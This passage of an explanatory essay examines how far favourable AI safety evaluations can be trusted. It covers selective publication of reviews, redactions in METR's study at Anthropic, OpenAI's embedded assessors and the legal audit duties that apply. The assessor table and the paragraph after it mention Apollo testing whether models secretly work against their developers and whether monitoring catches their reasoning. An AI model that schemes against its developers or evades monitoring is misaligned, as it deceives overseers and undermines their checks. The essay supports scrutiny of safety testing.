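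Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This requirement can make a favourable report hard to interpret. Suppose that a review has an 80% chance of finding a serious problem if there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. If a developer commissions one review, an unsafe model has a 20% chance of getting a favourable report. If the developer commissions four independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one, an unsafe model has a 59% chance of getting at least one that can be published. After seeing a favourable report, a reader who started from even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 17% in the first case and 37% in the second. Developers should therefore disclose how many reviews they commissioned, including any they didn't allow the reviewers to publish.

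Redactions cause a different problem, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement. This happened with METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study wasn't about jailbreaks, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the new evaluators' work, but it shows what readers may receive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that they are relying on its judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions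 make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others speed up too.

In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. Their tasks would affect a clean result in different ways.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Possible effect on a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models would secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Stronger, if it measures how often monitoring misses such behaviour |
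| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Stronger for that training run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Stronger, if it finds out what the tests miss |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Mainly a help to OpenAI in making repairs |

Apollo's work is the most relevant to clean results. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims. Two of them are clean results: that strong red-teaming doesn't get the models to subvert their developers' intentions, and that the models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If Apollo found that it often wouldn't be, the two clean results would lose much of their value.

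The terms of such an assessment can limit what the public learns. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which is the kind of information the "not tried" row in the invented report is meant to give.

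Critics think the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that no standards yet exist for such work. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

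The critics' point affects what a clean result shows, as well as openness. An assessor who can read only the tests a company selects may confirm that those came out clean, but talking to an engineer could reveal a failure that never reached a report. METR's wider access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of hearing about such failures. Neither company's programme has yet produced a published detection rate.

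### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. The documents go to regulators rather than the public, so this duty mostly improves disclosure, and only to a small group. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself. An independent second test could make a clean result considerably stronger, especially if the Commission's experts used methods the developer hadn't tried.

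The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closest to the payment card industry's retesting rule. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report on a model when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, an update doesn't necessarily involve new testing, and its value depends on how much the developer retests.

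Illinois has gone further on independence with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If the auditors only check that a developer followed its own procedures, readers will have more reason to believe the tests took place as described, but they won't know more about what the tests would miss. If the auditors repeat some of the tests, or try them on a model with a known weakness, the audit will strengthen the clean result itself. Even then, a developer that releases several versions a year will release some of them between audits.
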